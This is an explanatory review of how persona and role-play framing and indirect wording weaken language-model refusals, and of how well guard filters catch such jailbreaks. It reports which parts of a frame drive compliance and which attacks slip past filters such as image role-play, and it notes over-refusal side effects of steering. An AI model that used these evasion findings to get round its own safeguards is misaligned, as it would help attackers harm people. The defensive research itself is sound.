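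Another flaw in the comparison is that, for Llama and both Qwen models, only the plain requests came with a system message, a short standing instruction that told the model to be a helpful assistant. Some of the change could therefore be due to the missing message. But Gemma, which doesn't accept system messages, had none in either condition, and its refusals fell too. In the separate run, which kept the system-message setting the same throughout, mean refusal across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%, so the missing message can't be the main reason.

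### The sign of harm at the request and at the answer

A language model processes a prompt as a series of tokens that pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a state, a long list of numbers that the next layer updates. Chowdhury and colleagues recorded these states over the words of the request and at the answer start, the formatting tokens between the prompt and the model's first word.

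They then compared harmful requests with their harmless partners. If Ana's question about the date of her party were the harmful request, its partner might ask for the date of her next dental appointment. The team averaged the states for all the harmful requests and subtracted the average for all the harmless ones. The result is a contrast, a direction in which the model's states differ when the goal is harmful. Let $r$ be the contrast without a frame and $\delta$ the contrast with one. The projection score is

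$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

where $\langle \delta, r \rangle$ is the dot product and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means that the framed contrast is about as strong along the original direction as it was without the frame. A score near 0 means that almost nothing remains along that direction.

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose $r = (4, 0)$ and the frame changes the contrast to $\delta = (3.2, 2)$. The dot product is 12.8 and $\lVert r \rVert^2$ is 16, so the score is 0.8. If $\delta$ were $(0.4, 1)$ instead, the score would be 0.1.

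The team calculated the score separately for requests where the frame removed the refusal and requests the model still refused. The ranges below cover Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, with scores averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Test set | Outcome | Score at the request | Score at the answer start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Refusal lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench | Refusal survived | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
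| HarmBench | Refusal lost | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench | Refusal survived | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The scores at the request are high and nearly the same whether or not the model went on to refuse. The scores at the start of the answer are low in both groups, and lower where the refusal disappeared. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation". The model's internal sign of harm is still present when it reads the request, but has much less effect on the answer. Qwen3's scores of 0.07 and 0.09 at the start of the answer are consistent with this pattern, but it refused no framed requests, so it has no second group for comparison. The team found a similar pattern with automatically generated role-play prompts.

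A low score can mean that the contrast has shrunk or that it points in a different direction. For Llama on AdvBench, in cases where the refusal disappeared, the contrast at the answer start had turned away from its original direction and shrunk to 29% of its original length, compared with 99% at the request. Shrinkage is a more reliable sign than the change in direction that the refusal has disappeared. Twenty combinations of model, test set and frame included both cases where the refusal disappeared and cases where it remained. The contrast at the answer start had shrunk more where the refusal disappeared in all 20 combinations, but had turned further in only 13.

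The comparison is fragile because the models still refused few prompts under the persona frames. With one frame, Llama stopped refusing 453 AdvBench prompts and still refused four. The team repeated the analysis without the smallest groups and with a single reference contrast for both, and the gap remained.

The high scores at the request are partly expected, because these models process tokens from left to right and instructions placed after the request cannot affect the states over it. Some of the contrast at the request may also reflect only the different words used in harmful and harmless requests. At the start of the answer, the tokens are identical, so any difference must come from information the model carried forward from earlier tokens.

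The main lesson for defenders is that a model can detect harm in a request and still comply. A linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, could in principle detect signs of harm that the answer doesn't reflect. An input filter avoids the conflict between recognizing harm and staying in character, because its only task is to classify the input. Its verdict can still be wrong, since instructions in the text can sway a guard model.

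All of these requests were explicit, so the results don't show whether an indirect request, such as Ana's question about what to wear, would produce a similar sign.

### How the parts of a frame combine

Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each frame into persona, scenario and closing instructions, and tested every combination. The table shows averages across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, both test sets and all four frames. The remaining answers, such as safe discussion or off-topic text, were neither refusals nor harmful help.

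| Parts present | Refused | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

Alone, the scenario raises the rate of harmful help by 5.4 percentage points and the closing instructions raise it by 12.5. Together they raise it by 52 points, compared with about 18 if the two effects were additive.

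Prompts with similar refusal rates can also produce different amounts of harmful help. Combining a persona with a scenario leads to almost the same refusal rate as combining a scenario with closing instructions, but the second combination produces 15 points more harmful help. Counting only refusals would make the two combinations look about equally dangerous.

In the version of this experiment that included Qwen3, the judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 answers as uncertain, most of which it had labelled as harmful help. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful help by 38.4 points. If every uncertain label were wrong in the way that most reduces this effect, the increase would be 9.9 points, and the scenario and closing instructions might no longer reinforce each other.

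A persona alone raised harmful help by less than four points, which is another reason for filters not to treat every character as a warning sign. The parts of the prompt had most of their effect in combination, so a filter that evaluates the whole prompt has an advantage over one that searches for typical role-play phrases.

### Restoring refusal from inside

The projection scores show only that weak contrasts and lost refusals occur together. To test for a cause, Chowdhury and colleagues changed the states at the answer start and left the prompt alone. In an experiment they call "repair", they added back the part of the contrast that the frame had removed:

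$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha (r - \delta)$$

Here $h$ is the state of a framed harmful request and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With the best settings, Llama refused all the requests it had stopped refusing once they were framed. In the opposite experiment, removing the contrast from plain harmful requests made the models stop refusing up to 96.8% of them. The states at the start of the answer therefore influence whether the model refuses.

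On AdvBench, repair restored 99.2 points of refusal in Qwen3 with one frame but only 0.2 points with another. The results are exploratory because the team calculated the contrast from the same requests it used to test the repair. The team applied the repair only to harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show how it would affect harmless ones.

A different experiment did measure the side effects. The team used frames with a scenario and closing instructions but no persona, and shifted the model's internal states at the start of the answer towards their average without the scenario. They applied the same shift to harmful and harmless requests, with 258 pairs for each condition.

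| Model | Change in harmful help, harmful requests | Change in refusals, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 points | +33.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 points | +87.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 points | +13.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 points | +0.3 points |

The more the shift reduced the model's help with harmful requests, the more harmless requests it refused. Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from about 1% to 89%. The shift would therefore make a poor defence, and Chowdhury and colleagues present it as a way to explain the model's behaviour.

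The frames had evidently damaged ordinary answers as well as safety, so the refusals often replaced answers that were already bad. With one frame, 82% of Gemma's answers to harmless requests were incoherent, repetitive or irrelevant before the shift, and 9% were useful. After it, Gemma refused nearly all of these requests, but about 44% of its responses were useful, because a refusal can include a helpful alternative.

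A narrower change in Llama looked more selective. The team replaced the output of three attention heads, small components that bring in information from other parts of the text, with their output when the scenario was missing. Harmful help fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. However, only 14% of the harmless answers were useful before the change, so the test can't show that it preserves good answers. The team also tried it with only one frame and one test set. To use this method, a service would have to identify the scenario in each prompt so it could run the model without it, and users don't mark which words those are.

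### Evidence from commercial models

Chowdhury and colleagues studied English prompts and relatively small open models. People outside a company can't repeat these measurements on its closed models, but they can test how those models respond. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes 126,000 conversations with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in which persuasion tactics such as an appeal to authority raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. The tactics didn't involve role-play, but the results show that the wording around a request can still weaken refusals in more recent commercial models.

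*离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (鞭牛士Bianews, 2026), a Chinese account of tests by the news site TechCrunch in August, reports that an argument made during role-play led older Claude models to break Anthropic's content rules. The article says the argument failed on newer models, but that developers could still use the older ones.

A filter can protect an older model without retraining it, and developers also use filters with new models. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 and set them to block more borderline requests than its classifiers for earlier models did, accepting that they would also block more harmless prompts.

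## What happens when a text filter is placed in front of jailbreak prompts

In 2024, Ma and colleagues put Meta's original Llama Guard in front of four models that read both text and images. The success rate of text jailbreaks fell by about nine tenths on every model, so even an early filter can stop many attacks by checking their wording. The effect on persona frames is less clear because the benchmark doesn't record how many of its prompts contain one.

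### Llama Guard in front of four multimodal models

The attacks came from JailBreakV-28K, a benchmark that Luo, Liu and colleagues presented in *JailBreakV* (2024). They started with 2,000 harmful questions in 16 categories, such as fraud, malware and animal abuse. They applied known jailbreak techniques to the questions, tried the resulting 89,940 prompts on eight language models, and kept the 5,000 that worked on the most models. They paired each of these prompts with four images: a blank one, random noise, a photograph from a standard collection and a generated picture on the prompt's topic. This produced 20,000 text attacks. Another 8,000 attacks put harmful content in the image.

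The choice of image made little difference to how often the text attacks succeeded. One model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, gave harmful answers to between 59.9% and 63.2% of them, depending on the type of image. A filter that reads only the text therefore covers the part of these attacks that is mainly responsible for their success.

Ma and colleagues measured how often the text attacks succeeded with and without Llama Guard checking the text.

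| Model | Success without filter | Success with filter | Share of successes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 27.76% | 3.32% | 12.0% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 61.04% | 6.46% | 10.6% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 66.06% | 6.72% | 10.2% |
| LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B | 60.88% | 6.22% | 10.2% |

The last column is the second success rate divided by the first, which gives the filter's pass rate for prompts that would have succeeded without the filter. Its pass rate for all prompts may be different. Ma and colleagues don't report that overall rate, and the success rates don't show how Llama Guard classified attacks that would have failed anyway.

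The success rates do set limits on the overall pass rate, $q$. Let $a$ be the success rate without the filter and $b$ the rate with it. Every attack that still succeeded must have passed the filter, so $q$ is at least $b$. At most, all the attacks that would have failed also passed, so

$$b \leq q \leq b + (1 - a)$$

Llama Guard reads only the text, so its pass rate $q$ should be the same for all four models if they received the same prompts. The OmniLMM results give the tightest bounds on $q$, between 6.72% and 40.66%. If Llama Guard's verdict has little to do with whether a model would comply, $q$ is probably near 10–12%. The similar shares in the table fit that assumption, since Qwen-VL-Chat complied less than half as often as the other models, yet about the same share of its successful jailbreaks passed the filter.

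The 20,000 attacks contain only 5,000 different texts, and the filter's verdict on each text is the same whichever model is behind it, so the four rows aren't four separate tests of the filter.

Ma and colleagues also didn't test the filter on harmless prompts, so its false positive rate is unknown, and a filter that blocked nine out of ten prompts at random would produce almost the same table.

### How much of the benchmark is role-play

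Luo and colleagues sort their text attacks into three groups called Template, Persuade and Logic. The success rates they report for each group and overall imply that about 92% of the prompts are Template, 7% Persuade and 1.5% Logic.

Template combines two very different methods. One inserts the question into one of 78 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. The other, GCG, uses a computer search to find a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply when added to the question. Luo and colleagues don't say how many prompts came from each method. In the published dataset, *JailBreakV 28K*, the first entry labelled Template is a question attached to a string of symbols and word fragments, with no character or story.

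In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 prompts from a jailbreak-sharing site and classified 76 of them (97.44%) as some form of pretending. The number of attempts they list for each technique implies that 70 of the 78 ask ChatGPT to play a character.

Most of JailBreakV-28K is role-play if most Template prompts came from this collection, but there may be very little if most came from GCG. Choosing the strongest 5,000 prompts could also have changed the mix, so the role-play share could be almost anything up to about 90%.

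The mix of text attacks matters because a filter can block a GCG prompt without handling a persona. If half the text attacks were GCG prompts and Llama Guard caught all of them, an overall pass rate of 11% would mean that 22% of the other half got through.

The results also provide little evidence about indirect requests. Neither Template method changes the wording of the harmful question, so those requests stay explicit. Some prompts in the Logic group replace harmful words with veiled expressions, but that group has only about 75 prompts.

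Ma and colleagues had prompts that could have tested this more directly. For comparison with their image attack, they wrote a character description for each of their 400 test questions and put it in the typed text. The questions came from the same source as JailBreakV-28K.

| Model | Success, plain question | Success, question with a character |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.75% | 24.75% |
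| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 8.25% | 27.50% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 19.00% | 28.25% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 5.00% | 2.50% |

The character raised the success rate on three of the models and lowered it on Qwen-VL-Chat. Ma and colleagues didn't run these prompts through Llama Guard. Running both versions through it would have shown how much the character affected the filter as well as the model.

### The same model as filter and judge

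Luo and colleagues used Llama Guard to decide which candidate prompts had worked. Ma and colleagues then used it to filter the prompts and to judge whether the answers were harmful. If Llama Guard fails to recognize a kind of harm in both prompts and answers, the filter lets the attack through and the judge doesn't count the answer as harmful.

Suppose 100 attacks all produce harmful answers, but Llama Guard can't recognize the harm in 20 of them. As a filter, it blocks 72 of the other 80. As a judge, it counts 80 successes without the filter and eight with it, an apparent reduction of 90%. But 28 attacks still succeed, including the 20 it can't recognize, so the actual reduction is 72%.

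There is some evidence that Llama Guard makes this kind of mistake. *JailMeter* (2026), which compares ways of judging jailbreaks, found that when Llama Guard was used as a judge, jailbreak wording easily misled it into missing successful attacks.

Llama Guard did far worse in Wang and colleagues' test, which used GPT-4o as the judge. It let through 79% of the jailbreaks that had succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 10–12% in Ma and colleagues' test.

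The use of different judges can't fully explain the difference in results. Llama Guard let through over half of Wang and colleagues' prompts, while Ma and colleagues' results give an upper limit of 40.66%, even if their judge made mistakes. The prompts or the filter's settings must also have contributed to the difference.

One likely cause is that Luo and colleagues favoured prompts whose answers Llama Guard had flagged, so the benchmark probably contains more of the harms that Llama Guard recognizes. They also gave the judge a policy with the benchmark's 16 categories. If Ma and colleagues gave their filter the same policy, it was set to detect exactly the kinds of harm in the test.

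The choice of model probably affected the results too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused most of the jailbreaks by itself, possibly including many of the blatant requests that a filter would catch. Three of the four models that Ma and colleagues tested complied with over 60% of the attacks, so the filter had many more easy cases to stop. An operator with a well-trained model shouldn't expect a filter like this to block nine tenths of the jailbreaks that still succeed.

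### When the character and the request are in the image

Ma and colleagues' image role-play attack used the same typed instruction for every question. Llama Guard classified that instruction as safe, so the attack's pass rate was 100% and the filter did not reduce its success rate.

| Model | Text attacks, with filter | Image role-play, which the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 3.32% | 29.50% |
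| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 6.46% | 28.25% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 6.72% | 28.50% |
| LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B | 6.22% | 38.00% |

The text attacks were about twice as successful as image role-play on InternVL and OmniLMM when there was no filter. With a text filter in place, image role-play was four to nine times as successful as the text attacks, depending on the model. These ratios are rough because the text attacks were the strongest prompts from a large pool, while the image attacks used 400 ordinary test questions. But they show how an operator could add a text filter, measure a large improvement on text attacks and still have a system that fails about a third of the time against image role-play.

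Ma and colleagues tried two other defences against image role-play. The first was a safety system prompt that told the model to watch for malicious content in both the image and the text and to refuse requests that violate safety policy. The second was ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), in which the model checks its own answer and, if it finds the answer unsafe, captions the image and answers again from the caption alone. This moves the request back into text, where the model's safety training tends to work better.

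| Model | No added defence | Safety system prompt | ECSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B | 38.00% | 30.00% | 30.50% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 29.50% | 23.50% | 23.75% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 28.50% | 19.75% | 25.75% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 24.50% | 23.75% | 22.25% |

The best result was a reduction of about three tenths, for OmniLMM with the system prompt. The same system prompt removed only 3% of the successes on InternVL. (InternVL's starting rate is lower here than the 28.25% in the main results, and Ma and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

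On LLaVA, the system prompt worked much better against two earlier image attacks that didn't give the model a character to play, cutting their success rates from 20.50% to 1.75% and from 15.00% to 4.25%. The same pattern appeared with InternVL and Qwen-VL-Chat, but not with OmniLMM. An instruction to refuse may therefore have less effect once the model is playing a character. That would fit Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that persona frames weaken refusals even when the model still shows signs of recognizing harm. The attacks also differed in other ways, so the character may not be the only cause.

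### Newer filters on known personas

Chang and colleagues measured more directly how filters handle persona prompts. They combined 160 harmful instructions with each of two well-known templates, AIM and DevMode, which both tell the model to take on an unrestricted role. They also tested two automated attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN produces many versions of a jailbreak prompt, which they note all convey the same "developer mode" role. PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the prompt based on the target's answers.

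The table shows the share of attacks each defence detected. The results for the automated attacks are for prompts aimed at ChatGLM3-6B.

| Attack | PromptGuard | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI moderation | GuardrailAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 100% | 49.0% | 55.2% | 100% |
| DevMode | 100% | 64.8% | 40.4% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 71.9% | 51.2% | 100% |
| PAIR | 34.4% | 66.9% | 54.4% | 75.6% |

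PromptGuard reads only the input. For the other three, an attack counts as detected if they flag either the prompt or the answer, so their input checks alone may have missed more. Llama Guard 4's input check let through at least 51% of AIM prompts.

PromptGuard screens for attempts at manipulation, so it easily detects a fixed persona template. It was much worse at detecting prompts that PAIR kept rewording. Llama Guard 4 screens mainly for harmful content, and it detected about as many PAIR prompts as DevMode prompts. Using both filters would catch familiar role-play templates and some of the explicit requests that use unfamiliar framing.

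Chang and colleagues don't report how often the filters flagged the same 160 instructions without a template. Llama Guard 4 might have missed half of them even without the persona, so its result on AIM doesn't establish how much the persona reduced detection.

GuardrailAgent, the paper's own system, compares each prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreaks. If it finds no close match, it compares the prompt with summaries of 30 research papers on attacks. Its perfect scores on the AIM and DevMode templates are less impressive than they look, because the stored prompts include jailbreaks from the same online collection as those templates.

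Comparing prompts with known jailbreaks can also cause false alarms on ordinary role-play. Chang and colleagues give two examples of harmless prompts that GuardrailAgent flagged, and both involve a character. One asks the model to play a software engineer and suggest a debugging exercise for interns. It resembled a stored prompt in which the model plays a coding mentor, and the published part of that prompt is also harmless. The other asks a travel guide in Rome for a one-day itinerary. A filter that learns from a jailbreak collection may therefore block ordinary characters if the collection includes ordinary role-play prompts.

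Wang and colleagues used a larger sample of 1,000 jailbreaks from the internet but did not report role-play results separately. WildGuard let through 3.3% of them, a reasoning guard called GuardReasoner let through 0.9%, and PromptGuard let through none. PromptGuard did much worse on other attacks, letting through 94% of prompts from TAP, which also uses a model to rewrite prompts, and all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali.

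WildGuard and GuardReasoner performed more consistently across attacks, but Wang and colleagues list both among the filters with comparatively high false positive rates, measured partly on harmless prompts that sound toxic.

A capable general model doesn't necessarily make a good detector. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to read the user's side of 91 jailbreak attempts of various kinds and decide whether each was an attack. It caught 65.9% of them, and 78.0% when they also gave it their list of jailbreak techniques. With the list, it caught 13 attempts that it had previously missed, but missed two that it had previously caught.

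### Commercial cloud filters

Palo Alto Networks' *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* gives the clearest count of how many of a commercial filter's mistakes involved role-play. Its researchers tested the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms and finished before March 10, 2025. Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products and advertises them in the article, so it has a commercial interest in showing that built-in filters aren't enough.

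The team used 123 jailbreak prompts that human reviewers had previously found successful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They set every filter to its strictest level and used the same language model on all three platforms. The table shows the results for the input filters.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked | Jailbreaks missed | Missed jailbreaks using role-play | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
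| Platform 1 | 65 | 51 | 42 | 0.1% |
| Platform 2 | 112 | 11 | 10 | 0.6% |
| Platform 3 | 114 | 9 | 7 | 13.1% |

Platform 1's figures add up to only 116, and the article doesn't account for the other seven prompts.

Role-play prompts made up between 78% and 91% of the misses. The article doesn't say how many of the 123 prompts used role-play, so this doesn't by itself show that role-play is harder to detect. If 80% of the prompts used it, role-play would make up about 80% of the misses even for a filter that caught every type at the same rate.

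The counts give a range for the share of role-play prompts that each filter missed. There were at least 42 role-play prompts, because Platform 1 missed that many, and at most 114, because nine of Platform 1's misses were of other types. Platform 1 missed at least 37% of the role-play prompts, Platform 2 between 9% and 24%, and Platform 3 between 6% and 17%. Platform 1's lowest possible rate is higher than Platform 2's highest, so the choice of filter made a large difference.

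Most of the prompts that the filters missed did no harm in this test because the model refused or gave a safe answer. Five of the 51 prompts that Platform 1 missed led to harmful answers, and none of those missed by the other two platforms did.

In a second run, the team turned off the input filters and relied on the model and the output filters. The model refused 109 of the 123 prompts. The output filters stopped eight to 13 more, leaving five harmful answers on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and six on Platform 3. All six prompts that succeeded on Platform 3 used role-play, as did most of the five on Platform 1. Platform 3 had produced no harmful answers with only its input filter on, so its input filter was more useful than its output filter for these prompts.

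Platform 3's strictness also led it to block 131 harmless prompts, including 95 maths questions and 25 requests to review code. Platform 2 caught nearly as many jailbreaks and blocked only six harmless prompts. The harmless set consisted mainly of photography prompts, general knowledge questions, maths problems and Python code, so a fiction or companion service would need to test how often these filters block its own users' role-play.

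## Why filters tuned to explicit harm miss indirect requests

A filter can detect explicit wording inside a persona frame, but an indirect request may contain none. For example, if Ana asks a butler persona what to wear each day, a filter that ignores the persona detects only a question about clothes.

### The same requests in three wordings

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured the effect of indirect wording separately from role-play. The study used 647 harmful requests from public test sets, each in three versions. The indirect version implies its aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it with nothing softened. A language model wrote the missing versions, and two other models checked that all three versions asked for the same thing. Human annotators confirmed this on a sample.

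Given each version eight times, Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, complied at least once with 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne also ran four guards on the requests, setting each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts.

| Guard | Blunt, flagged | Direct, flagged | Indirect, flagged | Indirect and refused by Gemma, flagged | Indirect and answered by Gemma, flagged |
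|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 94% | 77% | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 99% | 89% | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 99% | 88% | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 76% | 74% | 59% | 63% | 55% |

Every guard flagged fewer requests as the wording became less direct. A filter only makes a difference on requests that the model would answer, and the guards did worse on the indirect requests that Gemma answered than on those it refused. This may partly explain why Llama Guard did worse on the successful jailbreaks in Wang and colleagues' test than on the full set.

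Gemma refused 344 of the requests in blunt wording but answered a softer version. The guards let through between 44% and 93% of those softer versions. The softer wording usually still drew out harmful content. For 297 of the 344 requests, two graders both found at least one of Gemma's answers harmful when they compared it with the original request. Lowering the thresholds helped, but even when the guards flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, they missed more than a third of these requests on average.

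Some versions that Karne calls indirect are probably explicit in the sense used here. One example replaces "how do I" with "how might one go about", which softens the tone but can leave the aim in the text. Ana's wardrobe question hides much more, so filters could do even worse on requests like hers.

Indirect wording also seems to affect the main model differently than a persona frame does. Chowdhury and colleagues found that a frame left the model's internal sign of harm nearly intact at the request. In Karne's test, indirect wording weakened that sign. For the 284 requests that Gemma refused in direct wording but answered in indirect wording, the sign fell by 2.4 standard deviations, measured against the spread among harmless prompts. A frame may therefore keep a model from refusing a request after detecting harm, while indirect wording makes the harm harder to detect.

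### GLiGuard's outputs and the prompts it misses

Zaratiana and colleagues published an error analysis with their 0.3-billion-parameter guard model, GLiGuard, in May 2026. Most guard models generate their verdict one token at a time, but GLiGuard processes the text together with the names of all the labels and scores every label in one pass. On a very short prompt, this took 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

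GLiGuard can give three outputs for a prompt:

- safety, which is either safe or unsafe;
- harm category, which is benign or any of 14 types of harm, such as violence or misinformation;
- jailbreak strategy, which is benign or any of 11 techniques, such as role-play or a hypothetical scenario.

The final rule combines only the first two. If $y_S$ is the safety output and $y_H$ the harm category, the verdict is

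$$\text{unsafe if } y_S = \text{unsafe} \ \text{ or } \ y_H \neq \text{benign}$$

and safe otherwise. The harm category can therefore turn a safe verdict into an unsafe one, but not the reverse. Zaratiana and colleagues chose this rule after comparing four combinations by F1 score.

| Outputs used | OpenAI's test set | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuard's test set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
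| Safety | 73.0% | 85.7% | 93.4% | 95.8% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| Safety, harm category | 69.0% | 85.2% | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| Safety, jailbreak strategy | 70.3% | 84.5% | 95.6% | 98.5% | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| All three | 66.9% | 84.4% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 87.3% |

Adding the jailbreak strategy to the other two outputs raised F1 slightly on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where nearly every harmful prompt was already caught. It lowered F1 by 2.1 points on OpenAI's test set because it caused more false alarms on borderline prompts. The safety output had already flagged most of the jailbreaks.

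The training labels probably explain some of this overlap. GPT-4.1 assigned a jailbreak strategy only to prompts already marked unsafe, and every safe prompt automatically got the label "benign". A harmless request for a butler character would therefore have the same label as a question about the weather. The strategy output learned to recognize role-play only in unsafe prompts, so it could add little to the safety verdict.

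The average of 87.7% is close to the 89.4% of PolyGuard-Qwen, the best guard in the comparison and over 20 times as large. But the average includes near-perfect scores on SimpleSafetyTests, whose prompts are deliberately unambiguous, so it is a poor measure of performance on indirect requests.

The team read a sample of GLiGuard's errors and found harmful requests inside elaborate fictional narratives and role-play personas. Other misses expressed harm without any harmful keyword or presented misinformation as an ordinary writing task. Some messages were harmful only in the context of the conversation. The team gives no counts, so it isn't clear which kind of miss is most common.

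GLiGuard also flagged harmless text. It marked the fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation and flagged a prompt that told the model to ignore earlier instructions and act as an experienced marketer. The GLiGuard paper argues that many other apparent errors were mistakes in the test labels. For example, one test set labels "Yes, that is the one." as unsafe, apparently because of the conversation it came from.

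### Labels that record the topic

A label such as "violence" or "fraud" describes a text's topic but not what the user is trying to achieve or how the prompt steers the model. Giarrusso and colleagues argue that such labels give a detector little to learn from in the early steps of an attack, before harmful content appears.

Labels can also be unreliable for the prompts where intent matters most. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel prompts from WildGuard's data that were hard for a group of classifiers to classify. The annotators wrote a sentence about what the user wanted, then decided whether the prompt was harmful. Their verdicts matched the original labels for only 72% of the prompts, and most of the disagreements were about adversarial prompts. Some of these prompts are ambiguous, since the annotators also agreed only moderately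 with one another (0.55, where 1 is complete agreement).

The team used 1,275 of these prompts to train models to state the user's intent before giving a verdict. For Ana's wardrobe question, a useful summary would be that she is trying to find out which day is special. The table shows average F1 on five other test sets.

| Model | Average F1 | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 74.9% | – |
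| Trained to copy the annotators' intents and verdicts | 79.2% | 4.7 ms |
| Trained to reason, rewarded for correct verdicts | 81.8% | – |
| Trained to reason, rewarded for correct verdicts and intents | 83.6% | 25.3 ms |

The best existing guard in the comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety 4B, averaged 80.9%. Intent training therefore works well overall, but it may help less with disguised requests. On WildGuard's test set, which includes many adversarial prompts, rewarding correct intents lowered F1 from 87.1% to 86.3%. Most of the average gain came from ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and XSTest, which largely tests for false alarms.

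An intent summary can also repeat the attacker's cover story. Ferrao and colleagues examined the simplest version's 205 errors on WildGuard's test set and found that 69% were harmful prompts misclassified as safe, often because the summary followed the prompt's framing. In Ana's case, the summary would be that she wants help choosing clothes. About 30% of the errors they examined persisted under all three of the more advanced training methods they tried.

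*DT-Guard* (2026) trains a guard model to identify the intent, then the harm category, and then give a verdict. It uses written reasoning only in training, which avoids the delay of generating it for every prompt.

An alternative to asking for the user's intent is to give the detector a list of jailbreak techniques. In Giarrusso and colleagues' test, this raised GPT-5's detection rate by 12 points. GPT-5 was still poor at identifying the techniques in a related test, naming 26% of technique families correctly with the list and 22% without it. All the conversations in the detection test were attacks, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 would flag harmless ones.

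### Training examples that are mostly blunt

Standard test prompts seem fairly direct. Gemma complied with 60 of Karne's 647 requests in their original wording and a similar number, 71, in direct wording. A guard trained on similar prompts could learn to associate harm with blunt wording.

Karne found evidence that Qwen3Guard treats blunt wording itself as a sign of harm. Karne calculated the average difference between the guard's internal states for indirect and blunt versions of the same request, then added that difference to the states for other indirect requests, leaving the text unchanged. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect, but a difference calculated from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. The study tested only one guard and doesn't rule out other causes.

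To correct the problem, Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on others. The second column covers 105 indirect requests that Gemma had answered, and the last column covers 24 harmful test sets not used in training. Every version had a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

| Added training data | Indirect requests caught | False positives, harmless indirect prompts | False positives, XSTest | Caught in 24 other test sets |
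|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, with harmless requests containing alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When only the harmful requests came in three wordings, the guard began to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Including harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly fixed this. The XSTest results show that harmless prompts containing alarming words remained a problem. For the last version, Karne added harmless requests containing such words and a penalty for changing the guard's existing scores on harmless text.

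The rise from 24% to 89% probably overstates the benefit for new attacks, because the same method produced the training and test wordings. The rise from 44% to 55% on the other test sets is a fairer estimate. Karne didn't train on persona frames, but the results support Rao and colleagues' decision to wrap both harmful and harmless prompts in jailbreak tactics.

Adding borderline harmless prompts to a guard's training data without matching harmful ones can make it worse. Karne took the version trained on harmful and harmless requests in three wordings and added 1,350 borderline prompts from OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal. Its detection of requests that use persuasion fell from 36% to 3.5%. Many of the OR-Bench prompts are indirect and close to a harmful topic, so the guard probably learned to treat this style as safe.

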